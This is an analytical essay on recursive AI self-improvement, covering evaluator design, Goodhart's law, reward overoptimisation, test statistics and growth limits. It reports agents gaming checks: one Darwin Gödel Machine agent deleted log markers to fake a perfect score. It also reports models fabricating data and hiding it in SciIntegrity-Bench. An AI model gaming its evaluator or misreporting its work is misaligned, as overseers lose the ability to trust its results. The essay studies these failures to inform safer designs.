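In 36,864 paired runs, feedback did not change which targets could be solved, but it reduced the number of checker calls. The reduction grew with the number of candidates, from less than twofold with nine to about 105-fold with 2,187. This is roughly what we would expect if each wrong answer ruled out half of the remaining candidates, since halving 2,187 eleven times leaves about one.

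Only a change in permissions could make a new target solvable. One example is a target that outputs 1 if the first four inputs are all 1, or if the last four are. If the agent may change only the first-round gates, the final gate is always AND. When the input is four 1s followed by four 0s, the right output is 1. But the second half of the program receives only 0s, and AND, OR and XOR all turn 0s into 0, so the final AND gate outputs 0. Every program that the old permissions allow gets this input wrong, so no search strategy can succeed. If the agent may change the final gate to OR, it can solve the target immediately without changing the other gates.

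Speed, then, depends mainly on the search strategy and how much the evaluator reveals about each failure, while scope depends first on what the system may change. But scope also affects speed. Opening the last three gates made the average search about 27 times as long without feedback, but less than twice as long with it. An informative evaluator can therefore make wide permissions practical, whereas designers whose evaluator returns only yes or no have a reason to keep permissions narrow.

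Lu's default settings open just one gate, which puts three targets within native reach. Opening all four first-round gates by default would raise that number to 81. This would look to a user like a big gain in ability, but the system could already have solved those targets with settings its rules allowed.

The experiment is a clean demonstration on a toy problem. Lu's agent is an ordinary search program with no neural network, and its checker can try every possible input, which is impossible for most real software. Cutting checker calls doesn't cut computing proportionally, because the agent still has to go through the candidates it doesn't check. An agent that can write Python is less tightly limited than one with a locked gate, since Python can express any computable process, and many of the Python agent's benchmark gains are probably gains in search.

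Lu also treats choosing a successor as a separate problem, because a system that tests many candidates will sometimes accept a bad one by luck. If it tests 1,000 useless successors and each has a 1% chance of passing, about ten will pass. To keep the chance of any false acceptance below 5%, each useless successor's chance of passing would have to be about 0.005%. Lu's conditions for a trustworthy choice include an error budget for the whole run, fresh tests for each comparison, and an allowance for the difference between the tests and real use.

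### What the Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows how these parts fit together in a system that edits real code. The system starts with a single coding agent, made of a language model and a modest amount of Python code that gives the model one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive. That agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its own code. The copy then takes a coding test.

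Kruel argued that somebody would have to define what the "self" is and which changes to it are legitimate. Those definitions were apparently not hard to write here. The self is a code repository, and a legitimate change is one that leaves the agent able to run and to edit code.

After 80 rounds, the system's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in existing Python projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. A run like this took about two weeks. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system's new code let it replace a specific piece of text instead of overwriting a whole file, and make several attempts at a problem and pick the best. The new code also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the starting code scored 19.0% and the improved code 59.5%.

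The system improved a lot even though it could not change the model's weights, the benchmarks, the time limits, or the process that stored agents and picked which one to modify next. It also helped that the agents writing the modifications improved. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent write every modification, progress soon tapered off. The full system therefore showed some strong self-improvement by Yudkowsky's distinction, because agents that were better at coding were also better at modifying agents.

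Its loose acceptance rule let any copy that could still edit code into the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. The line of agents that led to the best one included two drops in score, at rounds 4 and 56, so a rule that required a gain every round would have cut it off. The archive reduces the drift that a loose rule can cause, because it keeps earlier agents and the system tends to pick high scorers to modify. The system also favors agents it has modified less often. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always modified the latest working version, the results were worse.

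The selection process was kept fixed to save computing time, but it is also code, so an agent could in principle edit it. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, let the AI edit the procedure that modifies it. Somebody has to supply the first version of that procedure, but the AI can change it later.

An agent that can tamper with what its evaluator checks can raise its score without fixing the problem. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in the language model, which sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call, with imaginary results, instead of running the tool. Their code put markers in the logs whenever an agent really used a tool, so markers in the model's ordinary text meant that it was imitating a tool call. Agents could score up to 2 points for avoiding this and using real tools throughout.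 One agent scored 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications because it had removed the markers from the logs, against its instructions, which kept the checker from detecting the fault that was still there.

The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they saw this kind of gaming more often when the code was visible. Hiding the code was not enough in this case because the checker relied on logs that the agent could rewrite. To keep an evaluator fixed, designers have to protect the evidence it reads as well as its code.

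### Designs with a protected core

Some designers have protected the goal from the start. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2013) describes a system called AERA that grows from a small "seed" of code. The seed contains top-level goals, called drives, and a few simple rules that link causes to effects. AERA uses these rules forwards to make predictions and backwards to set subgoals. As it gains experience, it adds new rules and discards those that predict badly.

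Three things keep AERA within bounds: the goals and constraints its mission gives it, its limited computing power and knowledge, and the parts of its architecture that it can never rewrite. Those parts include the program that runs its rules and the code that manages its motivations. Nivel and colleagues keep the motivation code fixed because a system that could change it might escape the constraints its designers had set.

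AERA's gains can feed back into its learning even though its core is fixed. Better rules help it plan, and better plans direct its attention to events that matter for its goals, so it learns more useful rules. A shortage of computing time may also help, because AERA then works only on the most valuable tasks, and Nivel and colleagues expect the resulting efficiency to free time for more speculative learning. A prototype learned to hold a real-time conversation with people by watching others do it. This is decent evidence that a system can learn a complex skill from a small seed, but it doesn't show how fast such a system could improve at improving itself.

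Goertzel (2014) argued informally in *GOLEM* that an AI could keep its initial goals while radically increasing its intelligence. GOLEM is a framework that designers could put around many kinds of AI. Its GoalEvaluator calculates how well a possible future, including the AI's own future code, meets the goal. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) describes two versions. In a fixed GOLEM, the GoalEvaluator never changes, and neither do the component that tests programs, the top-level program or the structure of the system's records. In an adaptive GOLEM, everything can change with experience.

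The fixed version seems easier to prove safe. The adaptive version can learn more, and it avoids holding a very advanced system forever to requirements that a much less advanced one wrote. A GoalEvaluator that never changed also could not handle the kind of ontological crisis de Blanc describes, unless its designers had foreseen it.

But an adaptive GOLEM could lose its original goal. In *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), Goertzel sees no rational reason to expect such systems to end up with pathological goals like megalomania, and suspects they would more likely become compassionate. He presents this as an intuition, and his own analysis of self-revising goals gives little support for relying on it, because it left open the possibility that goals change radically before they settle.

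### Whether a score can be trusted if the system can rewrite it

A system can rewrite much of its own machinery without being able to change its final evaluator. In *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) built MetaRSI-v1, which can change its training data, its model's weights, and the prompts, memory and tools around the model. A scheduler decides which kind of change to make next and can rewrite the instructions for proposing changes. After each long round, another agent revises the scheduler. That agent's parameters never change, so the chain of improvers ends with it.

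No part of the system may alter the final evaluator, its test tasks, the rule for releasing a successor, or the record of resources used. A component that proposes changes may not also judge them.

With revisions to the scheduler, the average score rose by 26.2 points over five terms, compared with 20.7 without them. But the gain per term fell either way, from 7.2 points in the second term to 1.4 in the fifth with revisions, and from 4.9 to 0.7 without them. Gains also shrank for six leading models that could change only their data and the software around them, averaging 7.3, 2.8 and 1.2 points in three successive terms. A system that improves faster by rewriting its search strategy can therefore still run out of improvements to find.

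Tan, Sun and colleagues go on to propose five "laws" of recursive self-improvement, and say what would refute each of them.

1. The ease of checking results, more than the ability of the models, determines where people can build improvement loops. The law fails if the number of loops in a field follows the models' ability once ease of checking is held constant.
2. Any change to what a system does makes earlier descriptions of it out of date, so the cost of testing it again limits the pace. A loop that kept improving on old descriptions would refute this.
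3. An ability is the same whether it sits in the weights or in the surrounding software, but the costs differ. Training is a one-off cost, while extra instructions cost something every time the model runs. The law fails if a loop that can change only one of these improves without becoming more expensive to run.
4. A reported gain counts as a gain in ability only to the extent that the system can't rewrite the evaluator, the test tasks, the release rule or the resource record.
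5. No loop creates ability, so every real addition comes from outside. The law fails if training on material the system invents beyond its existing abilities measurably helps.

The evidence for these laws is uneven. To support the first, Tan, Sun and colleagues counted 55 improvement loops in 22 fields. In 53 of the loops, the evaluator was a test, an exact answer, a simulation or an attempt to reproduce a known result. After they controlled for ease of checking, the correlation between the models' ability and the number of loops was 0.45, which was not statistically significant. But that calculation used only 17 fields, too few to rule out a sizeable effect.

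AlphaZero is a problem for the third law as stated. It improved by changing only its network's weights, and each run of the network took no more computation as it got better. It fits the fifth law only if the rules of chess count as outside information. Tan, Sun and colleagues count an evaluator's verdicts as outside information. On that reading, AlphaZero's only outside information was a few pages of rules, and the law is easier to defend but less informative.

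The fourth law matters most for deciding what to fix in advance. It rests on the argument that, from inside the loop, a rise in ability and a looser definition of success produce the same score. Internal checks can't separate the two if the system can also rewrite those checks. Tan, Sun and colleagues say the law would be refuted if a system that could rewrite its evaluator made gains that held up under an evaluator it couldn't rewrite.

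Their own experiments don't test this, because the final evaluator stayed sealed throughout. The agent that deleted its log markers fits the law well, but it is only one case. The Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its evaluators, but it isn't a clear counterexample, because it tests them on known answers that stay fixed.

A proper test of the law would let a system rewrite everything, including the known answers, and then score it on a sealed exam. Some systems would probably pass. For example, a program that computes pi might be able to edit its own benchmark but never do so, and its gains in speed would be real. That would refute the law as worded, but its practical point would still hold, because nobody could have known the gains were real without the sealed exam.

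## Noticing when the measure and the goal come apart

An evaluator that a system can't tamper with can still measure the wrong thing. If the goal is also precise, the system may improve quickly in a direction nobody wanted. Kruel thought this danger was smaller than it looked, because a goal precise enough to guide improvement would probably also contain limits.

### Whether a precise goal brings its own limits

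Kruel expected that the detailed specifications an AI needs to measure its progress would include limits on time, space and resources. An AI would then be dangerous only if its makers got everything about self-improvement right and failed only at the part that makes it stop. He expected most projects to fail at self-improvement first, since it is the largest and most complicated part of the design.

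One commenter replied that specific goals are all too easy to state. "Maximise the number of paperclips" takes one line, but nobody knows how to write down "maximise human welfare without doing anything bad", because the boundary is hard to specify. Programmers could therefore easily write a goal that is precise enough to guide an AI's self-improvement but has a loophole in its boundaries.

Another commenter imagined Clip, an AI that has to make only 100 paperclips. Its code amounts to "ensure that there are 100 more paperclips than when I started". Clip soon has its paperclips, but it can never be certain they will continue to exist, so it surrounds them with defences and sends out probes to destroy anything that might one day threaten them.

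Setting the target at 100 clips doesn't limit Clip's effort. Suppose the finished clips have a 1% chance of disappearing, and each unit of effort halves the remaining risk. The first unit raises the chance of success by half a percentage point and the tenth by about a thousandth of a point. The gain never reaches zero, so an AI that cares only about the clips never stops. If Clip also counts each unit of effort as a loss of 0.01 percentage points, it stops after six units. A small penalty on effort is enough to make Clip stop, as long as it covers everything Clip does, including the work of any machines it builds.

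Kruel had also asked how an AI could be clever enough to teach itself Formula 1 racing and still overlook the rules. A commenter answered that the AI might know the rules perfectly and look for actions they don't prohibit. If the rules prohibit interfering with drivers during a race, the AI could still win within them by buying the rival teams and firing their best drivers, or by engineering a virus that halves everyone's reaction speed.

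Kruel was right that goals in practice usually come with limits. Nearly all the loops in the previous sections had limits on time or computing, and a goal with such limits gives an AI much less reason to go on forever. But he was wrong to infer that a detailed goal is also a limited one. A hundred pages on wire gauge and bending strength would define which objects count as paperclips without restricting how many the AI makes or how it gets the steel.

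Programmers tend to include the limits that a measurement needs, because without them the test never finishes. Limits that protect other things, such as rival drivers or the steel supply, don't affect the score, so a loop can improve for years without them. This also weakens Kruel's argument about where projects would fail. Programmers can see when self-improvement isn't working and try again, but they may not notice a missing limit until the system is capable enough to exploit it.

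*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an AI with a fixed goal that depends only on outcomes. A robot with random, untrained controls falls over and does little harm, but a superintelligent robot that maximises a random goal does all it can to rearrange the world, probably with catastrophic results. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a designer can make a highly capable AI safe only by supplying an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, restricting the AI's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

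So limits can work, as Kruel hoped, but somebody has to choose them, and in this model they restrict what the AI is able to do. The proof also assumes a goal that never changes, so it doesn't cover a system whose makers keep correcting its goal.

### Goodhart's law and the point where quality peaks

Goodhart's law states that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in the 1970s. In machine learning, the measure is often a reward model trained on people's choices between answers. A system that optimises hard enough for the reward model's score eventually gets worse at what people wanted.

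In 2022 this effect was familiar, but nobody had measured it carefully because human judgments are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

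They optimised in two ways. Best-of-*n* generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning trains the language model itself to earn a higher proxy score. In both cases they measured how far the optimised model had moved from the original by a distance *d*, the square root of the KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). The gain in gold score, *R*, closely followed these formulas:

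- best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

Here α reflects how fast quality rises at first, and β reflects how strongly optimisation reduces that gain. Both are fitted to the data and differ between the methods.

For best-of-*n*, true quality peaks at *d* = α/2β. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is a gain of 1.25 at *d* = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers to each question. At *d* = 4 the gain is only 0.8, the same as at *d* = 1, although the proxy score is much higher. At *d* = 5 the gain is zero, and beyond that the answers are worse than the original model's. Best-of-*n* would need almost 200 billion answers per question to reach *d* = 5, but reinforcement learning reaches such distances much more easily. With reinforcement learning, true quality peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). If α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at about 1.8 when *d* is about 4.5,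 and falls to zero when *d* is about 12.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the damage. They compared only two sizes of language model. The larger one started from a higher score, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance as the smaller one's.

Random error in the proxy can't alone explain the decline in true quality. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width. Half of any gain in the proxy is then noise and half is real improvement, so true quality keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike any the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words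 have stopped helping. They add that a more capable system might manipulate the proxy deliberately, which their models were too weak to do, and that their formulas might then fail.

They also calculated the effect of replacing the proxy along the way. Splitting the same distance among *k* freshly trained proxies adds β*d* ln *k* to the final gain. In the reinforcement learning example, four proxies would raise the gain at *d* = 4.5 from 1.8 to about 4.3. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that people supply new judgments for each proxy.

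### What later work found

The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits these too. Penalising long answers did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons between answers and *K* is the KL divergence, or *d*². Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, further optimisation brings no more real gain. Doubling the gain then requires quadrupling log *M*, for example by going from 1,000 comparisons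 to a trillion.

Their experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a large model standing in for people. The results fitted the predicted curve very well, but a curve in plain log *M* fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the curve's exact shape. They collected all the comparisons in advance. A loop that chose which answers to ask people about might do better, and they leave that case open.

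The harm from optimising a proxy depends partly on how extreme its errors can be. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws on recent theorems about the gap between a measure and a goal. Strong optimisation remains useful if very large errors are rarer than very large real gains. If the errors are more extreme than the gains, the highest scorers are mostly candidates that the proxy greatly overrates, and further optimisation can do harm. A system that picks the best of ten successors may never encounter such a candidate, but one that picks the best of a million probably will.

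Maier and colleagues conclude that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and they call for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. The 2022 formulas can predict the peak, but Gao and colleagues needed the gold score to fit them. A developer who had such a score for "become a better mathematician" would optimise it directly.

### Rising scores in real training runs

Accuracy can start to fall early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) follows a language model as it is trained on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, its proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of the run, on a larger set of 320 questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously answered wrong. Its answers had become longer,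 with more citations and legal jargon, so anyone judging them by style would have thought the model was improving.

The same thing can happen when agents write code for competitions. *AgentGA* (2026) traces four lines of descent in which each program builds on an earlier one. Development scores, which the system used to guide its search, rose in all four, but leaderboard results improved in only two. The four lines came from the best and worst runs, so they don't show how common the problem is.

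*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that corrected itself. AI agents at Amazon took over the post-training of a language model with 30 billion parameters. Post-training makes a model better at particular tasks after it has learned to predict text. The agents worked without human help for several weeks on a public competition in reasoning puzzles. In each round, eight agents tried different training recipes from the same starting point, and another agent used the results to rewrite the search policy for the next round. The final model scored 0.86 on the leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and ranked 8th of about 4,000.

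| Round | Development score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting recipe) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The development and leaderboard scores rose together for two rounds. In round 3, the agents concentrated on equation puzzles, the model's most obvious weakness, and raised its accuracy on them from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. The development score rose by 0.09, but the leaderboard score rose by only 0.01. When an agent reduced the weight of these puzzles in training, the model got worse at them, but its leaderboard score didn't fall. Under the next search policy, the agents therefore tried changes that might lower the development score while raising the leaderboard score, and these produced the best model.

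Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery, because the system changed what it counted as evidence. Chen and colleagues call it the first observation in the field to suggest that a loop can escape a corrupted measure of its own progress. Both descriptions are fair, but people had prepared the system to do this. In instructions the agents couldn't edit, they had made the leaderboard authoritative and told the agents to treat a gap between the leaderboard and development scores as a signal. With only the development score, round 3 would have looked like the campaign's greatest success. The agents themselves worked out which puzzles caused the gap and what to do about it.

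It was also a single campaign, and the leaderboard score rose by only 0.01 after the change of policy. The leaderboard could itself become a misleading target if a system consulted it for hundreds of rounds instead of four.

Another approach is to widen the measure before it misleads. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes a loop that adds harder problems and related benchmarks to what it observes, and each addition led to further gains. The prompts and control rules it developed, used unchanged on seven separate benchmarks, also raised the average score from 30.3 to 37.2 with one language model and from 35.7 to 42.3 with another.

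### When finishing is the measure

In automated research, finished reports are easy to count, but some tasks can't be finished honestly. For *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) built 33 tasks on which an agent should admit that it can't get a sound result. They ran seven models on each task, and human reviewers judged the results. Of the 231 runs, 15.6% involved outright misconduct and another 18.6% had less serious problems.

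In one task, the agent had to analyse sensor readings from industrial machines, but the data file contained only column headings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows. It then gave vibration and temperature figures for machines that didn't exist and drew up a maintenance schedule for them.

The researchers then repeated the three missing-data tasks with and without instructions that pressured the agent to finish. These instructions forbade it to stop because of errors, missing data or uncertainty.

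| | With pressure | Without pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that made up data | 36 of 63 (57.1%) | 35 of 63 (55.6%) |
| Runs that made up data and hid it | 13 of 63 (20.6%) | 2 of 63 (3.2%) |

Pressure hardly affected whether the agents made up data, but it greatly affected whether they admitted it. The paper concludes that the drive to complete a task comes from training as well as from instructions. Its summary overstates the results by saying that all seven models made up data when data was missing. The detailed results record no made-up data from GPT-5.2 in any of the repeated runs.

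These models weren't improving themselves, but a loop that rewarded finished reports would favour successors with this habit. An automated judge might miss it. When Yang and colleagues gave language models a checklist for each task and asked them to grade the runs, their accuracy stayed below 85%.

### Measuring drift

Developers can calculate the correlation between the proxy score and the true score for recent candidates, but only if somebody can supply true scores for at least a sample of them. *Better Call Reward* calculates this correlation continuously through training. It stayed around zero and was often negative, so a higher reward gave no information about whether an answer was correct.

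Other methods look for changes in the output. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) let a small language model revise its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 rounds each. It combined four kinds of change into a "Goal Drift Index", with weights learned from examples that people had labelled. The weights were 38% for changes in meaning, 29% for changes in the statistical distribution of outputs, 21% for structure and 12% for vocabulary. The process stopped if the index passed 0.44, if an answer failed all of its fixed constraints, if the risk of losing earlier gains grew too high, or if quality had barely changed for three rounds.

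Quality rose by 18.3% on coding tasks and 16.8% on mathematics, and the model broke no constraints in either area. On questions that test truthfulness, quality rose by only 3.8%, and the model broke constraints 170 times, 91 of them by fabricating something. Average drift stayed below the threshold in all three areas, so the index alone would not have revealed the fabrications that separate checks found.

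The paper's account of when the process converged is unreliable, because it gives the share of tasks that converged as both 27.5% and 91.5%. More fundamentally, the index measures how much the outputs have changed, so a large improvement also registers as drift, while a system that faithfully pursues a mistaken goal may show none.

### A sound loop with an outdated question

Suppose an AI's goal is to prove theorems from a list that mathematicians drew up in 2026. Two years later, a new theory turns half the list into routine exercises. Lean still accepts only valid proofs and nobody has tampered with anything, but the AI's score rises faster than ever because those problems have become easy. The number of proofs still measures the stated goal exactly, even though that goal no longer reflects what mathematicians care about.

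Chen and colleagues call this "frame lock-in". They point out that other common failures, such as narrowing outputs or overconfident answers, show up in quantities the loop already tracks. Frame lock-in doesn't, because the loop judges everything by the outdated criterion. Because their instructions were to trust the leaderboard, the Amazon agents could discover that their development score was misleading. But nothing in those instructions would have led them to check whether the leaderboard's puzzles were still worth solving.

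There is little direct evidence of a loop stuck for long on an obsolete goal. Chen and colleagues cite agents that rediscovered the right answer in simulated physics while defending a mechanism that their own data contradicted. They also cite repeated research campaigns that improved AI behaviour without accumulating knowledge of method. In both cases, success on a narrow criterion hid failure on a broader one, but neither shows such a loop. One would be hard to study because someone outside the loop has to decide that its goal is obsolete.

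Adding a measure of relevance, such as how often mathematicians cite the results, would help only until that measure also went out of date. A vague goal has an advantage here, because an AI told to become a better mathematician could abandon the 2026 list, while one told to prove the theorems on it has no reason to. People can recover some of that flexibility by giving a precise goal an expiry date, after which they have to renew or replace it.

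### Signs to look for

Someone judging a claim of rapid self-improvement can look for these signs that the measure and the goal have separated:

- The score that the system optimises rises much faster than an outside score. The figures for each round are more useful than the final ones, because they show when the two parted.
- Among recent candidates, those with higher internal scores no longer do better on the outside test.
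- Most of the gain comes from one part of the test, and reversing it leaves the outside score unchanged.
- Answers get longer or sound more expert as the score rises, but independent checks don't find them more accurate.
- The system claims to have completed every task. Mixing in a few impossible ones shows whether it will admit failure.
- A score suddenly becomes perfect, as when the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent deleted the markers its checker relied on.
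- A longer test reverses the result of a short one, as in the theorem about bounded scores that rise while true scores fall.
- The goal limits only what the test needs in order to run, and nobody has listed what the system must leave alone.
- Nobody outside the loop has recently asked whether the goal is still worth pursuing, or nobody who asks has the authority to change it.

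## Estimating how fast the loop can run

Even when the measure still tracks the goal, luck can hide whether a successor is better. Suppose two identical copies of a coding agent each attempt a different set of 100 tasks, and the agent passes about half of the tasks it is given. Their scores will differ by 7 points or more about a third of the time. If the loop always adopts the higher scorer, it will often change versions without improving. Gathering more evidence before choosing would make this less common, but each round would take longer.

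### How many tests a gain needs

Statisticians usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there isn't one (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). Calculating the number of tasks from there takes three steps.

1. If each version attempts *n* independent tasks and passes a share *p* of them, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).
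2. The evaluator calls a difference significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To clear that bar 80% of the time, the real gain *d* has to be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.80 in all.
3. Setting *d* equal to 2.80 standard errors gives *n* = 2.80² × 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*².

Near a 50% pass rate, detecting a gain of *d* takes about *n* = 3.92/*d*² tasks per version, or about 392 tasks for a 10-point gain and 9,800 for a 2-point gain. A gain one-fifth the size needs 25 times as many tasks, so a loop slows as its easy improvements run out and the gains get smaller, even if the evaluator doesn't change.

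A loop can save a lot of testing by testing several changes together. Five changes worth 2 points each add up to a 10-point gain, which 392 tasks per version can detect. But the result won't show which of the five helped, and the loop can accept a harmful change along with four good ones.

Paired tests, in which both versions attempt the same tasks, also reduce the number of tasks needed. An unusually hard set lowers both scores, and only the tasks that one version passes and the other fails help distinguish them. If these make up a share *q* of the total, the evaluator needs about 2.80² × (*q* − *d*²)/*d*² tasks. The table applies this formula to a 2-point gain.

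| Tasks on which the versions differ | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 |
| 20% | 3,900 |
| 10% | 1,950 |
| 4% | 780 |

When *q* is 50%, the two versions' results are as unrelated as two coin tosses, and pairing saves nothing. A successor with one small change usually behaves much like its parent, so *q* is often low and the saving is large. The tasks still have to be independent, because 10,000 small variations on 100 problems contain much less information than 10,000 separate problems.

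Long tasks are scarce. The January suite from METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had only 31 tasks that would take a skilled person eight hours or more. Without pairing results by task, a test with 31 tasks can reliably detect only a gain of at least about 36 percentage points.

Random noise can look like improvement even when the goal is as precise as a shorter training time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps, an average gain in speed of about 4% a step. METR then had six AI models look for further gains. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to find some, but careful checking showed that these were noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, which on a run this short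 is a second or two. Newer models may do better, but they too will be looking for small gains in a program that is already heavily optimised.

### How much a slow check costs

Suppose a round takes ten days, eight to propose and build a successor and two to check it. If AI makes proposing and building 100 times faster, the eight days shrink to 0.08 and the round takes 2.08 days. The loop runs only 10/2.08 ≈ 4.8 times as fast. Even if proposing and building took no time, the loop would run only five times as fast.

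This is Amdahl's law, a rule that engineers first applied to computers. If a share *s* of the work stays at its old speed and the rest becomes *k* times as fast, the whole becomes 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*) times as fast. In the example, checking went from 20% of the round's time to 96%. At that point, speeding up the other work further has little effect, but halving the checking time raises the overall speed-up from 4.8-fold to 9.3-fold.

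Noise makes the delay worse. Suppose each later round produces half the gain, so the evaluator needs four times as many tasks to detect it and the check takes eight days on the same computers. The round now takes 8.08 days, nearly as long as before AI sped anything up. More computers could bring the check back down to two days by running the tasks side by side, but they can't shorten a single task that takes a day to run.

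Tasks other than tests can also limit the loop's speed. OpenAI expects that hard-to-automate tasks could hold back progress as they take up a larger share of its researchers' work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

### What a minimum generation time rules out

Some models of self-improvement predict that an AI's ability will reach infinity on a definite date. In the most common one, ability *A* grows at a rate *kA*^*r*. If *r* = 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is greater than 1, ability goes to infinity in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. For example, with *k* = 1, *r* = 2 and a starting ability of 1, ability reaches 10 at time 0.9 and 100 at time 0.99, and passes every finite level before time 1.

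The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous. A real system has to finish one round before the next can benefit from it. If each round adds *A*², the same rule gives abilities of 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. Ability grows very quickly but stays finite after any finite number of rounds, so a singularity would require infinitely many rounds in a finite time.

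Ord's theorem therefore has two conditions, and growth is singular only if both hold. The generation times must shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, and the gains must add up to more than any fixed limit. Suppose the *n*th round takes 1/*n* of a year and multiplies ability by 2^*A*. Ability grows extremely fast, but the total time, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … years, is infinite, so there is no singularity. If instead the *n*th round takes 1/*n*^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/*n* to ability, the total time is finite and ability still grows past any limit, so there is a singularity.

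A minimum checking time breaks the first condition. In the earlier example based on Chalmers, each generation was 10% more intelligent than its parent and ran twice as fast, so the total time stayed below four years. If each generation also needs a month of checking that never gets shorter, fifty generations take about 8.2 years and a hundred take about 12.3. The loop settles at 12 generations a year, and intelligence then grows about 3.1-fold a year.

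The table shows the fastest possible growth for other minimum times, if checking takes up the whole round and every successor passes.

| Minimum checking time | Rounds in a year | Yearly growth at 1% a round | Yearly growth at 10% a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 | 1.04-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 1 month | 12 | 1.13-fold | 3.1-fold |
| 1 week | 52 | 1.7-fold | 142-fold |
| 2 days | 182 | 6.1-fold | 34 million-fold |

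The last figure is implausible, so nobody should expect 10% gains to continue through 182 rounds. Not every combination in the table is possible in a real loop either, because detecting a gain one-tenth the size takes about 100 times as many tests, which makes the check longer.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the time each round takes can get arbitrarily close to zero. By default, he expects a strong feedback loop to produce growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity in a finite time. Once rounds stop getting shorter, growth can keep getting steeper only if each round achieves more.

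The time each generation takes varies widely between loops. The Darwin Gödel Machine's generations took about four hours each, while Amazon's agents, which had to train a model every time, needed several weeks for a handful of generations. Loops that depend on new chips or a new large model can take months or years per generation.

Researchers usually describe trends in AI progress with doubling times, but the generation time can't be worked out from a doubling time alone. A loop that doubles its ability in each one-month round has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it in each two-month round. If the doubling time falls, the rounds may be getting shorter, or the improvement in each round may be getting larger.

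### Whether compute becomes the limit

If more computers can shorten a check, a loop that seems limited by checking may actually be limited by computing power, or "compute". This matters most for a software-only acceleration, in which AI quickly improves its own algorithms while the supply of chips stays the same.

Ord describes how economists model this. The amount of AI research labour is the number of chips multiplied by *A*, which here means how efficiently AI runs on them. More efficient AI supplies more research labour, which makes AI more efficient. But researchers duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number multiplies their output by only 2^λ, where λ is at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find, at a rate β. Efficiency then grows at a rate proportional to *A*^(1 + λ − β), which is faster than exponential only if λ is greater than β.

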